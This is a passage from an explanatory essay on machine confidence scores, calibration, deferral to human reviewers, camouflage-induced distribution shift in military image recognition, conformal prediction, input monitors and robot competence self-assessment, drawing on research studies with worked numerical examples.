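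Like the vision system that failed in fog, software can have a low ECE and still give useless scores. If the software in this example gave all 1,000 detections a score equal to its overall accuracy, 84 percent, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the scores to pick out the 200 weak ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether confidence identifies the images that a system gets wrong. ECE also depends on how testers draw the bands and is unreliable when the test set is small, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

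### When to hand a case over

The standard rule for deferral dates from 1970 and bears the name of its author, Chow. It compares two costs. Let a wrong label cost 1, and let handing the case to a person cost *c*, a fraction of that. If the machine's top label has probability *p* of being right, keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The machine should hand the case over when that is more than *c*, or in other words when:

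*p* < 1 − *c*

If deferring to a human is a fifth as bad as making an error, the machine should defer whenever its most likely answer has less than an 80 percent chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need an exact probability for this. It only needs to judge correctly whether the probability is above 80 percent, so the difference between 88 and 96 percent doesn't matter.

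*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule does not account for the person's errors. If the person is wrong 15 percent of the time, the expected loss from handing over is *c* + 0.15, and the threshold in the example drops from 80 to 65 percent. The person's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that, when only errors count, the best rule compares the machine's chance of error on each case with the person's chance of error at that moment.

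For the 1,000 detections, either threshold sends the 200 low-confidence cases to a person. Suppose that the person gets 85 percent of them right:

| | Right among 800 high-confidence cases | Right among 200 low-confidence cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 720 | 120 | 840 (84%) |
| Machine hands over the 200 | 720 | 170 | 890 (89%) |

The person looks at 200 cases, a fifth of the total, and the team makes 110 errors instead of 160. If the person grew tired and got only 55 percent of those 200 right, the team would make fewer errors by leaving them to the machine.

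*Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gain in an experiment where a classifier judged whether images contained a hidden object. The researchers measured the classifier's uncertainty by altering each image in several ways, such as cropping it or changing its colours, and checking how much the classifier's output changed. Eight volunteers then viewed the images with the highest uncertainty, one per second, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A second program used the recordings to determine whether the volunteer had noticed an object.

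| Share of images handed over | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9% |
| 10% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 90.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a hidden object and on images without one. The brain readings alone averaged only 77 percent, well below the classifier. They still helped because the classifier was right only about half the time on the fifth of the validation images it was least certain about. A 40 percent handover included too many images on which the classifier was more accurate, and for three of the eight volunteers the team then did worse than the classifier alone.

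Yang and colleagues also looked at the classifier's errors. People could easily recognize its false alarms, but they also had trouble seeing the objects it missed. Deferral may therefore do more to prevent a strike on an empty wood than to find a hidden launcher.

### What a new camouflage does

The images in that experiment all came from one collection, so the classifier had trained on the same kind of camouflage that it later faced. An enemy can change its camouflage. Suppose that a new pattern cuts accuracy on the 800 high-confidence detections from 90 to 60 percent, while their scores stay at 90:

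| | Right among 800 high-confidence cases | Right among 200 low-confidence cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new camouflage | 720 | 170 | 890 (89%) |
| After it | 480 | 170 | 650 (65%) |

No score has changed, so the machine hands over the same 200 cases and looks to the operator exactly as it did the day before. Errors rise from 110 to 350, and 320 of them are in the group that no person reviews. The ECE has gone from zero to 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, but the unit can't calculate that without knowing the right answers.

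Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images to which they had added simulated cloud and other disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but a rule meant to withhold low-confidence labels withheld almost none. Networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. On the two datasets where every network received the same colour images, both groups had an expected calibration error of about 0.02 in clear conditions. Under severe cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the specialised networks and 0.25 for the general ones.

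Detectors show similar falls in accuracy on military images. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. On a 100-point scale that combines finding a vehicle with identifying its type, the detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and still clearly visible, but the detector had difficulty telling similar types apart when branches or netting covered their distinguishing details. The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence, so it doesn't show how many of the new errors a deferral rule would have caught.

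Accuracy fell more steeply with radar images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle. It correctly classified 96.8 percent of new images from the same places as the training images, and 22.8 percent of images from other places.

### Why the scores stay high

Shaya's next test suggests one reason. Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every image, and a network could still identify it from the ground around it 75.6 percent of the time in familiar places, but only 6.9 percent of the time in new ones. Particular vehicles tended to appear against particular backgrounds, and the network had learned to use this as a shortcut. The shortcut lowered accuracy in new places, where it rose from 22.8 to 30.8 percent when Shaya hid the background and left only the vehicle.

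A shortcut can raise a network's confidence as well as cause errors. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes overconfidence on changed images largely to fine visual detail. Networks use this detail as a shortcut to very high scores, but a change of conditions tends to alter it most. For example, a camouflage net might happen to produce a texture that the network strongly associates with trucks.

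There is also a mathematical reason for high confidence on inputs very far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLUs, a common component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and as an input moves in one direction within a region, each label's raw score changes at a constant rate. The outermost regions extend forever, so an input that moves far enough in one direction ends up in a region where one label's score grows faster than all the others, and the gap keeps widening.

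Suppose a classifier has only two labels, truck and launcher. With each step an input takes away from the training data, the truck score rises by 1 and the launcher score by 0.5. After 2 steps, the truck score is 1 point higher, and softmax gives truck a probability of 73 percent. After 10 steps, the lead is 5 points and the probability is 99.3 percent. The classifier's confidence has risen even though the input has become less like a truck or anything else in the training data.

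The theorem proves that in almost every direction, confidence in some label approaches 100 percent as the input moves outward. It requires that no two labels have scores that change in exactly the same way within a region, which is nearly always true. It also requires inputs without upper or lower limits, so Hein and colleagues say it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels can't be darker than black or brighter than white. A truck under a new net isn't far from the training data in this sense either, so shortcuts explain that case better. The theorem does show that designers can't assume a network will have low confidence on strange input. A network that bases its scores on distance from stored examples, by contrast, spreads its confidence almost evenly over the labels when the input is far from all the examples.

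These errors differ from the ones that deferral catches. A blurred image that could show a truck or a launcher gives both labels substantial scores, so the uncertainty is visible in the scores. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when the training data didn't include a particular camouflage. It sometimes lowers the score too, but when it doesn't, no threshold can separate the wrong labels from the right ones. In the camouflage example, raising the threshold from 80 to 89 percent changes nothing, and raising it to 91 percent sends all 1,000 cases to the person.

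### Can a machine learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

The obvious solution is a detector that flags unfamiliar input, regardless of the machine's confidence score. Such a detector has to recognise things it has never seen examples of. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a program can learn to do this. They call detection learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, some training method using only those examples gets ever closer to the best result possible for its type of model. The method must do this for every situation in a specified set, because nobody knows in advance which one will arise.

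A proof shows that no method can succeed if the set contains every possible situation. The obstacle is that the same image could come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar object. A launcher under a tarpaulin, for example, may look just like a truck under one. Whether the detector should flag that image depends on how common disguised launchers are, and truck photographs contain no information about that.

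Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result, which applies even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It holds if the family of models has limited flexibility (technically, a finite VC dimension), could flag any given input as unfamiliar, and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. Roughly speaking, however many training examples there are, unfamiliar inputs could still be in too many places.

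Fang and colleagues also describe conditions under which detection can be learned. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough network can learn it, provided familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 256^10,000 possible versions, so a guarantee about what happens as training examples accumulate is of little use in judging a system trained on a few thousand. A more useful result is that detection can be learned when unfamiliar images stay a minimum distance from familiar ones. For example, a system trained on handwritten digits could learn to reject photographs of aircraft. Fang and colleagues say that detection may not be learnable when unfamiliar objects closely resemble familiar ones, and they leave the general question open.

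These theorems cover objects whose correct label isn't on the system's list, such as a new type of launcher. A known launcher under a new net is a slightly different problem, because the correct label is available and the system fails to choose it. The longer 2024 version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves similar limits for detectors that only rank inputs by how unfamiliar they seem. It concludes that engineers shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

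In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the earlier negative results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of training data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard in which the amount can depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform standard. This improves the theory, but a military buyer would still have trouble using it, because the amount of data required may depend on an enemy vehicle nobody has seen.

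Experiments suggest that unfamiliar objects are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The method in *VOLTA* (2026) scored 0.90 when the unfamiliar images were pure noise. In a different test, where the unfamiliar images were new categories from the same collection as the familiar ones, it scored 0.57, comparable to the best of the other methods. An enemy's new launcher is likely to resemble the second case, since it will have wheels, a cab and perhaps a cover taken from an ordinary truck.

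### Rescaling, ensembles and wider training

Engineers have four main remedies, and each depends on an assumption that a new camouflage can break:

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Nothing formally; it usually brings confidence close to accuracy on average | New images resemble the ones used to set the temperature |
| Ensemble | Nothing formally; it often makes confidence more accurate | The networks make different errors |
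| Conformal prediction | A list that contains the right label in, for example, at least 90% of cases overall | New cases come from the same source as the calibration cases |
| Separate monitor | Usually nothing beyond its record in tests | Unfamiliar input differs in some way that the monitor measures |

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 in the launcher example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence in "launcher" drops from 84 to 63 percent, but the label doesn't change. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of images with known answers. Guo and colleagues found this simple correction surprisingly effective, but they assumed that later images come from the same source as that set. A temperature that is right for last month's vehicles leaves the confidence at 90 percent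 for the new camouflage. Temperature scaling also doesn't solve the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, because with a temperature of 2 the input just has to go twice as far to reach the same confidence.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities the system averages. If three networks give "launcher" 95, 90 and 31 percent, their disagreement lowers the system's confidence to 72 percent. If all three have learned the same shortcut, they agree on the wrong answer and the average stays high.

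The evidence on ensembles is mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks, with realistic changes such as a different hospital scanner or region. Ensembles were among the most effective ways to improve calibration after such changes, and worked best when their members started from large pretrained models. Lehmann and colleagues found that neither ensembles nor temperature scaling could offset the damage from cloud in images. One likely explanation is that Lehmann's team kept the pretrained network fixed, so the parts that could vary between ensemble members all received the same description of the cloudy image.

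Both groups found that methods which improve calibration under changed conditions can worsen it under normal ones. Roschewitz and colleagues report that this often happens on familiar images. In Lehmann's tests, a third method, the Gaussian-process probe, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it in clear conditions. A commander who mostly sees familiar vehicles may not want that trade-off, especially if it sends many more correct labels to a busy analyst.

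Engineers can also train a system on unfamiliar sights before an enemy presents them. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing AI to add camouflage to their training photographs, and the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9. Painting black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden objects. The score for vehicles under foliage rose from 54.1 to 74.2, but for multi-spectral camouflage, which the editing AI drew badly, it went from 75.4 to 70.9, a change within the variation between training runs. After the editing AI was trained on 14 pairs of images of real multi-spectral camouflage, the score could reach 79.8. This method works for camouflage that somebody has already photographed or can at least describe.

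### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the only one of the four remedies with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the single label with a list of labels, and makes the list long enough to contain the right one as often as the designer chooses. The most common version works in four steps:

1. Engineers collect calibration images that the network didn't train on, say 99 of them, with known answers.
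2. For each image they calculate how badly the network did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right label.
3. They sort these 99 numbers from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent guarantee they take the 90th, because 90 percent of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new image, the system lists every label whose number is 0.80 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 20 percent.

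If a classifier gives an image 55 percent for launcher, 40 percent for truck and 5 percent for silo, conformal prediction produces the list "launcher, truck". A list with two labels is a natural reason to ask a person. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) discusses extending the method from labels to the boxes that software draws around objects, for aircraft that find the runway with a camera.

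The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the network is, though a poor network produces longer lists. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the lists can miss the right label more often than promised if the new images come from a different source. Suppose the network gives a launcher under a new camouflage net 95 percent for "truck" and 3 percent for "launcher". The list then contains only "truck", which looks like the most certain result the system can give.

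The 90 percent is also an average over all cases, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that it doesn't carry over to subgroups. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 objects are trucks and 50 are launchers. If the lists contain the right label for 900 of the trucks and none of the launchers, the system still achieves 90 percent overall. It can then fall below 90 percent without any change in how the vehicles look. If the enemy moves in launchers until they make up half of the objects, and the lists perform as before on each type, they contain the right label only 47 percent of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) produced a failure of this kind by changing only the mix of diagnoses in a test set.

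Newer versions of conformal prediction tolerate some changes in the data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested methods on different mixes of 26 groups of images. The adapted methods met their target for every mix, while the standard method missed it for some. One adapted method, designed for the worst case, was far more cautious than necessary. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to any change within a class that the designer specifies beforehand. An armed force could use such methods to prepare for a different mix of desert, forest and snow. But a camouflage nobody anticipated falls outside the class, and recalibrating for it takes images with known answers, which the force won't have when the camouflage first appears.

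### Separate monitors

A monitor is a second program that checks whether the input resembles what the main system was built for. It can warn of a problem even when the main system's confidence is high. Lehmann and colleagues cite two examples for satellite images. TARDIS looks for unusual activity inside the network, and SHRUG-FM combines signs of unfamiliar terrain with the main system's uncertainty in mapping floods, landslides and burned land.

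Monitors have done well in some settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a monitor that flags unfamiliar objects in road scenes, with an average false positive rate of 2.5 percent over five standard tests and almost no extra computing. Its designers trained it with artificial examples of such objects. Objects on a road usually aren't designed to blend in, so the result may not hold against an enemy who designs a decoy or a net to fool the monitor.

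A monitor can help even if it flags right and wrong labels at the same rate. Suppose that in the camouflage example it flags half of the 800 high-confidence detections, and that the person gets 85 percent of those right. The person is then right on 340 of these 400 cases, where the machine was right on 240, and the total rises from 650 to 750. However, the person now has to examine 600 cases instead of 200. If the person misjudges the new camouflage as often as the machine does, the total stays at 650 despite the extra work.

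Some of the most useful warnings come from outside the image. Radar systems compare each image with a library of known vehicles seen from various angles, and these libraries have gaps. Shaya tested what happens when the library has images of most vehicles at the angle in use but lacks a few. In the widest gap, 45 degrees, the network correctly identified 9 percent of the images of the missing vehicles and labeled 90 percent of them as a vehicle that the library did cover at that angle. It was right on 69 percent of the images of covered vehicles, so an operator could easily conclude that it worked at that angle. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted only labels, not confidence scores.

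Since the radar always records its own angle, Shaya proposes that software compare it with the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. The rule doesn't require a better network, but Shaya hasn't yet tested it for handing over cases. It would also miss a vehicle that isn't in the library at any angle.

A unit can also test the machine's confidence by checking a random sample of its high-confidence labels. If the error rate is still 10 percent, the unit will find six or more errors in a sample of 20 only about 1 percent of the time. If a new camouflage has raised the error rate to 40 percent, it will find six or more about 87 percent of the time. This test works whatever the cause of the errors, but only if the unit has a trustworthy way to learn the right answers, such as a second kind of sensor or a patrol sent to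 look.

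## Does it help when a machine reports its own competence?

A confidence score covers one label at a time, but a commander who sends a robot to deliver supplies wants to know whether it will get there. Some machines can estimate this before setting off and revise the estimate on the way. Engineers call a report of this estimate a competence self-assessment. In the experiments so far, most of them small or simulated, people did better with informed reports, but they also tended to follow reports that were random guesses.

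In 2019 DARPA began a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning to develop learning systems that could work out how well they would do a given task under given conditions, and tell their human partners in terms those partners could understand. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that DARPA asked research teams to measure. *Coverage* is whether the assessment includes everything that affects competence, and *correctness* is whether it gets the effect of each influence right. *Fidelity* is how accurately the machine predicts its level of performance, and *reliability* is whether it then keeps to that level.

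Researchers have addressed fidelity most directly, by comparing forecasts with results. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. A robot that forecasts an 80 percent chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The score measures the forecast, not the robot's skill, so a robot that correctly predicts its own failure does well. Coverage is much harder to demonstrate, since nobody can list every influence in advance. The programme's public results are methods and demonstrations, and there appears to be no published test of a fielded military system that reports its competence this way.

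### Five questions about a task

One of the most fully described methods is factorized machine self-confidence, which Nisar Ahmed, Brett Israelsen, Nicholas Conlon and colleagues developed, largely at the University of Colorado Boulder. Their running example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal its cargo. A human dispatcher decides whether to approve each trip. The same decision arises when a military supply truck has to avoid an enemy patrol.

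The truck plans with a world model, which contains the situations it could be in, the actions it could take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and points for good and bad results. A program called a solver then searches for the plan that earns the most points on average. Each of the five factors checks a different part of this process:

| Factor | Question | What could lower it for the truck |
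|---|---|---|
| Alignment quality | Did the machine understand what the user wants? | The dispatcher said "be careful", and the software has to guess how much delay that is worth |
| Model quality | Does the world model match what really happens? | A road is much rougher than the model predicts |
| Solver quality | Is the planning software good enough for this task? | The road network is too large to search in the time available |
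| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results of the plan good enough? | The only road to the destination passes the gang |
| Past experience | How have this machine and similar ones done before? | The truck has never driven in this town |

A machine can do badly on one factor and well on the rest. In one simulated delivery task, the truck had the best possible plan but still got caught slightly more often than it arrived, because the task was so hard. In another, its results were poor because the solver hadn't finished. The outcome score was low in both, but more computing time would fix only the second problem. A dispatcher also needs the solver-quality score to tell the two problems apart.

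Solver quality compares the machine's planning software with a version the designers trust, on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two are equally good. A solver that looked ten steps ahead scored 1.01 on a network of 13 junctions but 0.43 on a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead. Someone who had watched the truck succeed on the smaller network would have had no reason to expect the lower score.

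### From simulated runs to a report

Outcome assessment is the most tested factor. The machine simulates its plan many times, compares the results with the minimum the user will accept, and converts the comparison into a score.

Suppose the truck gets 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and loses 100 for each step on the road, which are the values that Israelsen and colleagues use. The dispatcher will accept any result of 0 or better, which means arriving within ten steps. The truck simulates 100 trips:

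| Simulated result | Trips | Points for each trip |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 4 steps | 60 | 1,000 − 400 = 600 |
| Arrives after 12 steps | 20 | 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 |
| Caught after 3 steps | 20 | −1,000 − 300 = −1,300 |

The software averages the gains above the user's minimum over all 100 trips, then does the same for the shortfalls below it:

average gain = 0.6 × 600 = 360

average shortfall = 0.2 × 200 + 0.2 × 1,300 = 300

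score = (gain − shortfall) ÷ (gain + shortfall) = 60 ÷ 660 = 0.09

The score runs from −1, when every simulated trip falls short, to +1, when every trip beats the minimum. In the team's later experiments, the robot reported scores from −0.25 to 0.25 as "fair" confidence, higher scores as "good" or "very good", and lower scores as "bad" or "very bad". This truck would report fair confidence because, although it succeeds in 60 trips out of 100, the losses from captures cancel out most of the gains.

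The report also depends on what outcome the user will accept. A more patient dispatcher might accept −500, which allows 15 steps. The average gain is then 720 and the average shortfall 160, so the score rises to 0.64. The truck now reports good confidence, although the plan and simulations have not changed.

A single score can hide very different risks. Suppose one robot beats the minimum by 10 points in 99 trips out of 100 and misses it by 330 in the other. A second robot misses the minimum by 10 points in 99 trips and beats it by 2,970 in one. Both score 0.5, although the second nearly always fails. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and describe a version that counts only how many trips succeed and fail. That version would distinguish these two robots, but it would treat a short delay and a capture as equally bad.

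Other designs report more than one number. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, had a robot estimate its chance of success, where it would most probably fail and how long it would need. The predicted point of failure may be the most useful of the three, since a supervisor could let the robot drive most of the way and take over where it is likely to fail.

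### Do people decide better with the report?

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested outcome assessment on 155 people recruited online. Each participant supervised a simulated robot on a grid and could see only the squares near the robot and those it had already visited. Hitting a crater ended the task at once, and debris could send a self-driving robot into the wrong square. The participant could let the robot drive, steer it by hand or abort the mission. Participants began each task with five bonus points. They lost all five for failing, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each step they drove by hand.

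Before each task, the robot ran 100 simulations. It reported its confidence in some tasks and nothing in others. The researchers gave some participants robots whose reports came from the simulations, and others robots that picked a report at random. They also varied how well the robots drove.

Participants failed significantly less often with the informed reports than with no report. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, but their published test result seems to imply a smaller one, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants also aborted more missions when they had a report. Some missions that would have failed may therefore have been aborted instead, which saves the robot but doesn't complete the delivery.

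People took over more of the driving when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, as the designers intended. But they tended to do this whether the reports were informed or random. The researchers left the random reports out of their statistical test of failures, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from accuracy rather than from having any warning at all.

A separate study with 255 people used the doughnut truck. Participants saw a map and approved or cancelled each trip. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot for captures and a little for cancellations. According to Israelsen and colleagues, those who received both the outcome and the solver reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

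Both experiments support augmentation, because people did better with the report than without it. But the experiments are weak evidence about soldiers, because the participants were online workers doing simple tasks, and each robot's simulations used a good model of a small artificial world.

### Updating the forecast during a mission

A machine's forecast of its own competence, made before departure, can go out of date as soon as something falls across the road. The machine could repeat its simulations every second, but that takes a lot of computing. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) use model quality to decide when a new forecast is worth computing.

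The robot stores the positions that its simulations predict for each moment of the trip. As it drives, it uses those predictions to calculate the probability of being at least as far from the expected position as it is now. This probability is called the surprise index, and a lower value means a bigger surprise. Suppose the simulations put the robot 10 metres along its path after 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If it has covered 9.5 metres, the index is 0.62 and nothing happens. If it has covered only 8 metres, the index is 0.05. Once the index drops below the designer's threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its current position and reports the result.

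The researchers ran 20 trips in each of three conditions, in simulation and then with a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. The average index behaved as they had hoped:

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model matches the surroundings | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground that the model lacks | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path that the model lacks | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Checking the index took about 0.003 seconds, while a full new forecast took 46 seconds. A small robot can stop and wait that long, but an aircraft in flight usually can't. A higher threshold triggered more forecasts, which made the robot's current report more accurate but used more mission time.

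The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the robot's occasional forecasts with forecasts that the same software made at every step. When the threshold is high, the shortcut gives nearly the same answer as constant re-simulation. The researchers didn't compare the forecasts with how often the robot succeeded, so the test doesn't show whether the forecasts are right.

They also ran ten demonstrations with a human supervisor. When a cardboard box appeared in front of it, the robot reported very bad confidence, and the supervisor drove it around the box by remote control. The robot then reported very good confidence and finished the trip by itself. The supervisor was the study's first author, who knew exactly what the reports meant. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a more demanding study, in which 21 people had to divide their attention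 between a live robot and other tasks, but it doesn't report results.

*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applied outcome assessment to a case closer to military use, an uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance mission with several targets. It found that the scores could reflect changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the results its users wanted.

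### When the world model is wrong

The robot uses the same world model to make its plan and to judge it. If the model leaves something out, the plan and the forecast of how well it will work are both likely to be wrong, and in the same direction.

Israelsen and colleagues imagine that fuel becomes expensive, so the gang stops chasing trucks and waits in ambush where escape is difficult. If the ambush catches half of the trucks that would have arrived in four steps, captures rise from 20 to 50 trips in 100, and an accurate model would give a score of −0.59, or bad confidence. The truck's model still has the gang chasing trucks, so the truck keeps reporting 0.09, or fair confidence. Running a million simulations would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because they would all use the outdated model.

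The framework has two safeguards. A low model-quality score is a warning not to rely on the outcome score, and the user sets the minimum standard, so the machine can't lower it to make a task look easier. Israelsen and colleagues concede that these give only limited protection, because most of the data still come from the machine's own version of the task.

Model quality did correct the forecast when the box blocked the robot's path, but the conditions were favourable. The software monitored the robot's position, which stopped changing. The box also had a printed tag that let the camera identify it, so the software could add a similar box to its world model. Without that step, the new simulations would have shown a clear road, and the robot might have reported good confidence while it stood in front of the box.

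An ambush gives no such warning. The truck is exactly where its model predicts until the gang appears, so the index stays high. The index would also stay high if an enemy fed the vehicle false satellite-navigation signals that agreed with its plan. A vague model makes the index less sensitive, because almost any observation is consistent with it. If the standard deviation in the earlier example were 4 metres instead of 1, falling 2 metres behind would give an index of 0.62 instead of 0.05. Before its first trip in a new place, the truck has no observations to compare with the model.

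Records from other trucks that have already run into the ambush could lower the past-experience score before this one leaves. However, Israelsen and colleagues describe past experience as one of the harder factors to turn into a formula, and no such records would exist until a first truck had been lost.

Researchers at Brigham Young University have worked on monitors that don't need to simulate the task. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* (2023) describes one that tracks whether the assumptions behind a robot's design still hold. For the truck, these might include dry roads and working ground sensors. It can raise an alarm even when the simulations look good. But a complex machine depends on a huge number of assumptions, and Israelsen and colleagues point out that designers can't know beforehand which ones will matter. The monitor can't check an assumption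 that nobody wrote down, such as "the gang will chase us".

A second program can also learn when to distrust the first assessment. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, trained one on four features and tested it on a simulated navigation task and a robot arm. It separated likely successes from likely failures very well, even when the first assessment did so much less well. Because such a program learns from records of past successes and failures, it can correct consistent overconfidence that shows up in them, but it has no obvious way to account for an enemy tactic that has never appeared there.

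For a military team, the best check on the truck's forecast may be a source that doesn't use the truck's model, such as a drone that has just flown over the route.

### Is more trust a gain?

Many of these studies also measure trust, but an increase in trust isn't necessarily a success. In the grid experiment, informed reports raised trust only slightly, by an amount that wasn't statistically significant. The robot's driving skill had a large effect, so participants seem to have based their trust mainly on what the robot did.

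Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, found a much bigger increase, using image labels instead of whole tasks. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, each worked with two image classifiers, both 80 percent accurate. For each of 50 pictures, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. One classifier based its requests on the softmax probability of its label. The other used an extra network trained to predict whether the label was right.

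Participants rated their trust after every picture. It was 34 percent higher for the classifier with trained self-assessment in the first round of eight people and 52 percent higher in the second, or about 40 percent overall. The other results matter more, because they show what people did with that trust. These are the averages from the first round:

| | Softmax probability | Trained self-assessment |
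|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that people let through (of about 10) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Unnecessary takeovers (of about 40 correct labels) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

People caught about three-quarters of the machine's errors instead of about half, and interfered less when it was right. The pattern was the same in the second round.

The comparison may overstate the trained method's advantage. In the first round, the classifier initially asked for help when its confidence was below 50 percent, then adjusted this threshold to the participant's behaviour. Softmax probabilities are often too high, so the softmax classifier may have asked too rarely at first, and a better threshold might have closed part of the gap. The pictures were also clear photographs of things like cats and ships, which most people could label almost perfectly without a machine. The experiment didn't test people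 alone, but they would probably have scored higher than the team's 95 percent. If so, the machine's self-assessment saved them effort without making the team more accurate than its human member.

Warmsley and colleagues note that all 16 participants had experience with AI and could review the machine's answer after every picture. They add that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially when a complex system encounters something new. Their pictures came from a familiar collection, so the experiment doesn't show how new camouflage would affect the requests for help.

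Trust can also rise without any improvement in selectivity. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* separates reliance, which is what people do, from the match between their trust and what the system can do. People whose trust is badly matched may still rely on the system heavily. Suppose a robot could complete 80 of 100 possible missions and would fail the other 20, and a supervisor decides which to approve:

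| | Successful missions approved (of 80) | Failing missions approved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 70% of both kinds | 56 | 14 |
| Trusts more, and approves 90% of both kinds | 72 | 18 |
| Trusts more, and approves 90% of the good and 30% of the bad | 72 | 6 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds 16 successes and 4 failures. This is an improvement if a failure wastes an hour, because the supervisor had been underusing a capable robot, but not if one failure does more harm than four successes do good, as it might when the robot is expensive or a convoy is following it. Moving to the third row is better however much harm a failure does.

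A survey of trust can't distinguish the second row from the third. Norton (2022) proposes separate measures for the robot's assessment, its communication of that assessment, the person's understanding of it and the robot's perception of the person. The grid experiment used random reports, some of which could be right by chance. A military test could add deliberately wrong reports and count how often supervisors with another source of information overrule them.

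## Do language models know what they do not know?

Language models have a fair amount of self-knowledge, but it is uneven, and much of it never reaches the person who reads the answer. A delivery robot can simulate its trip a hundred times before it sets off, but a language model that has to say what a ship is carrying has no such simulation to run. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

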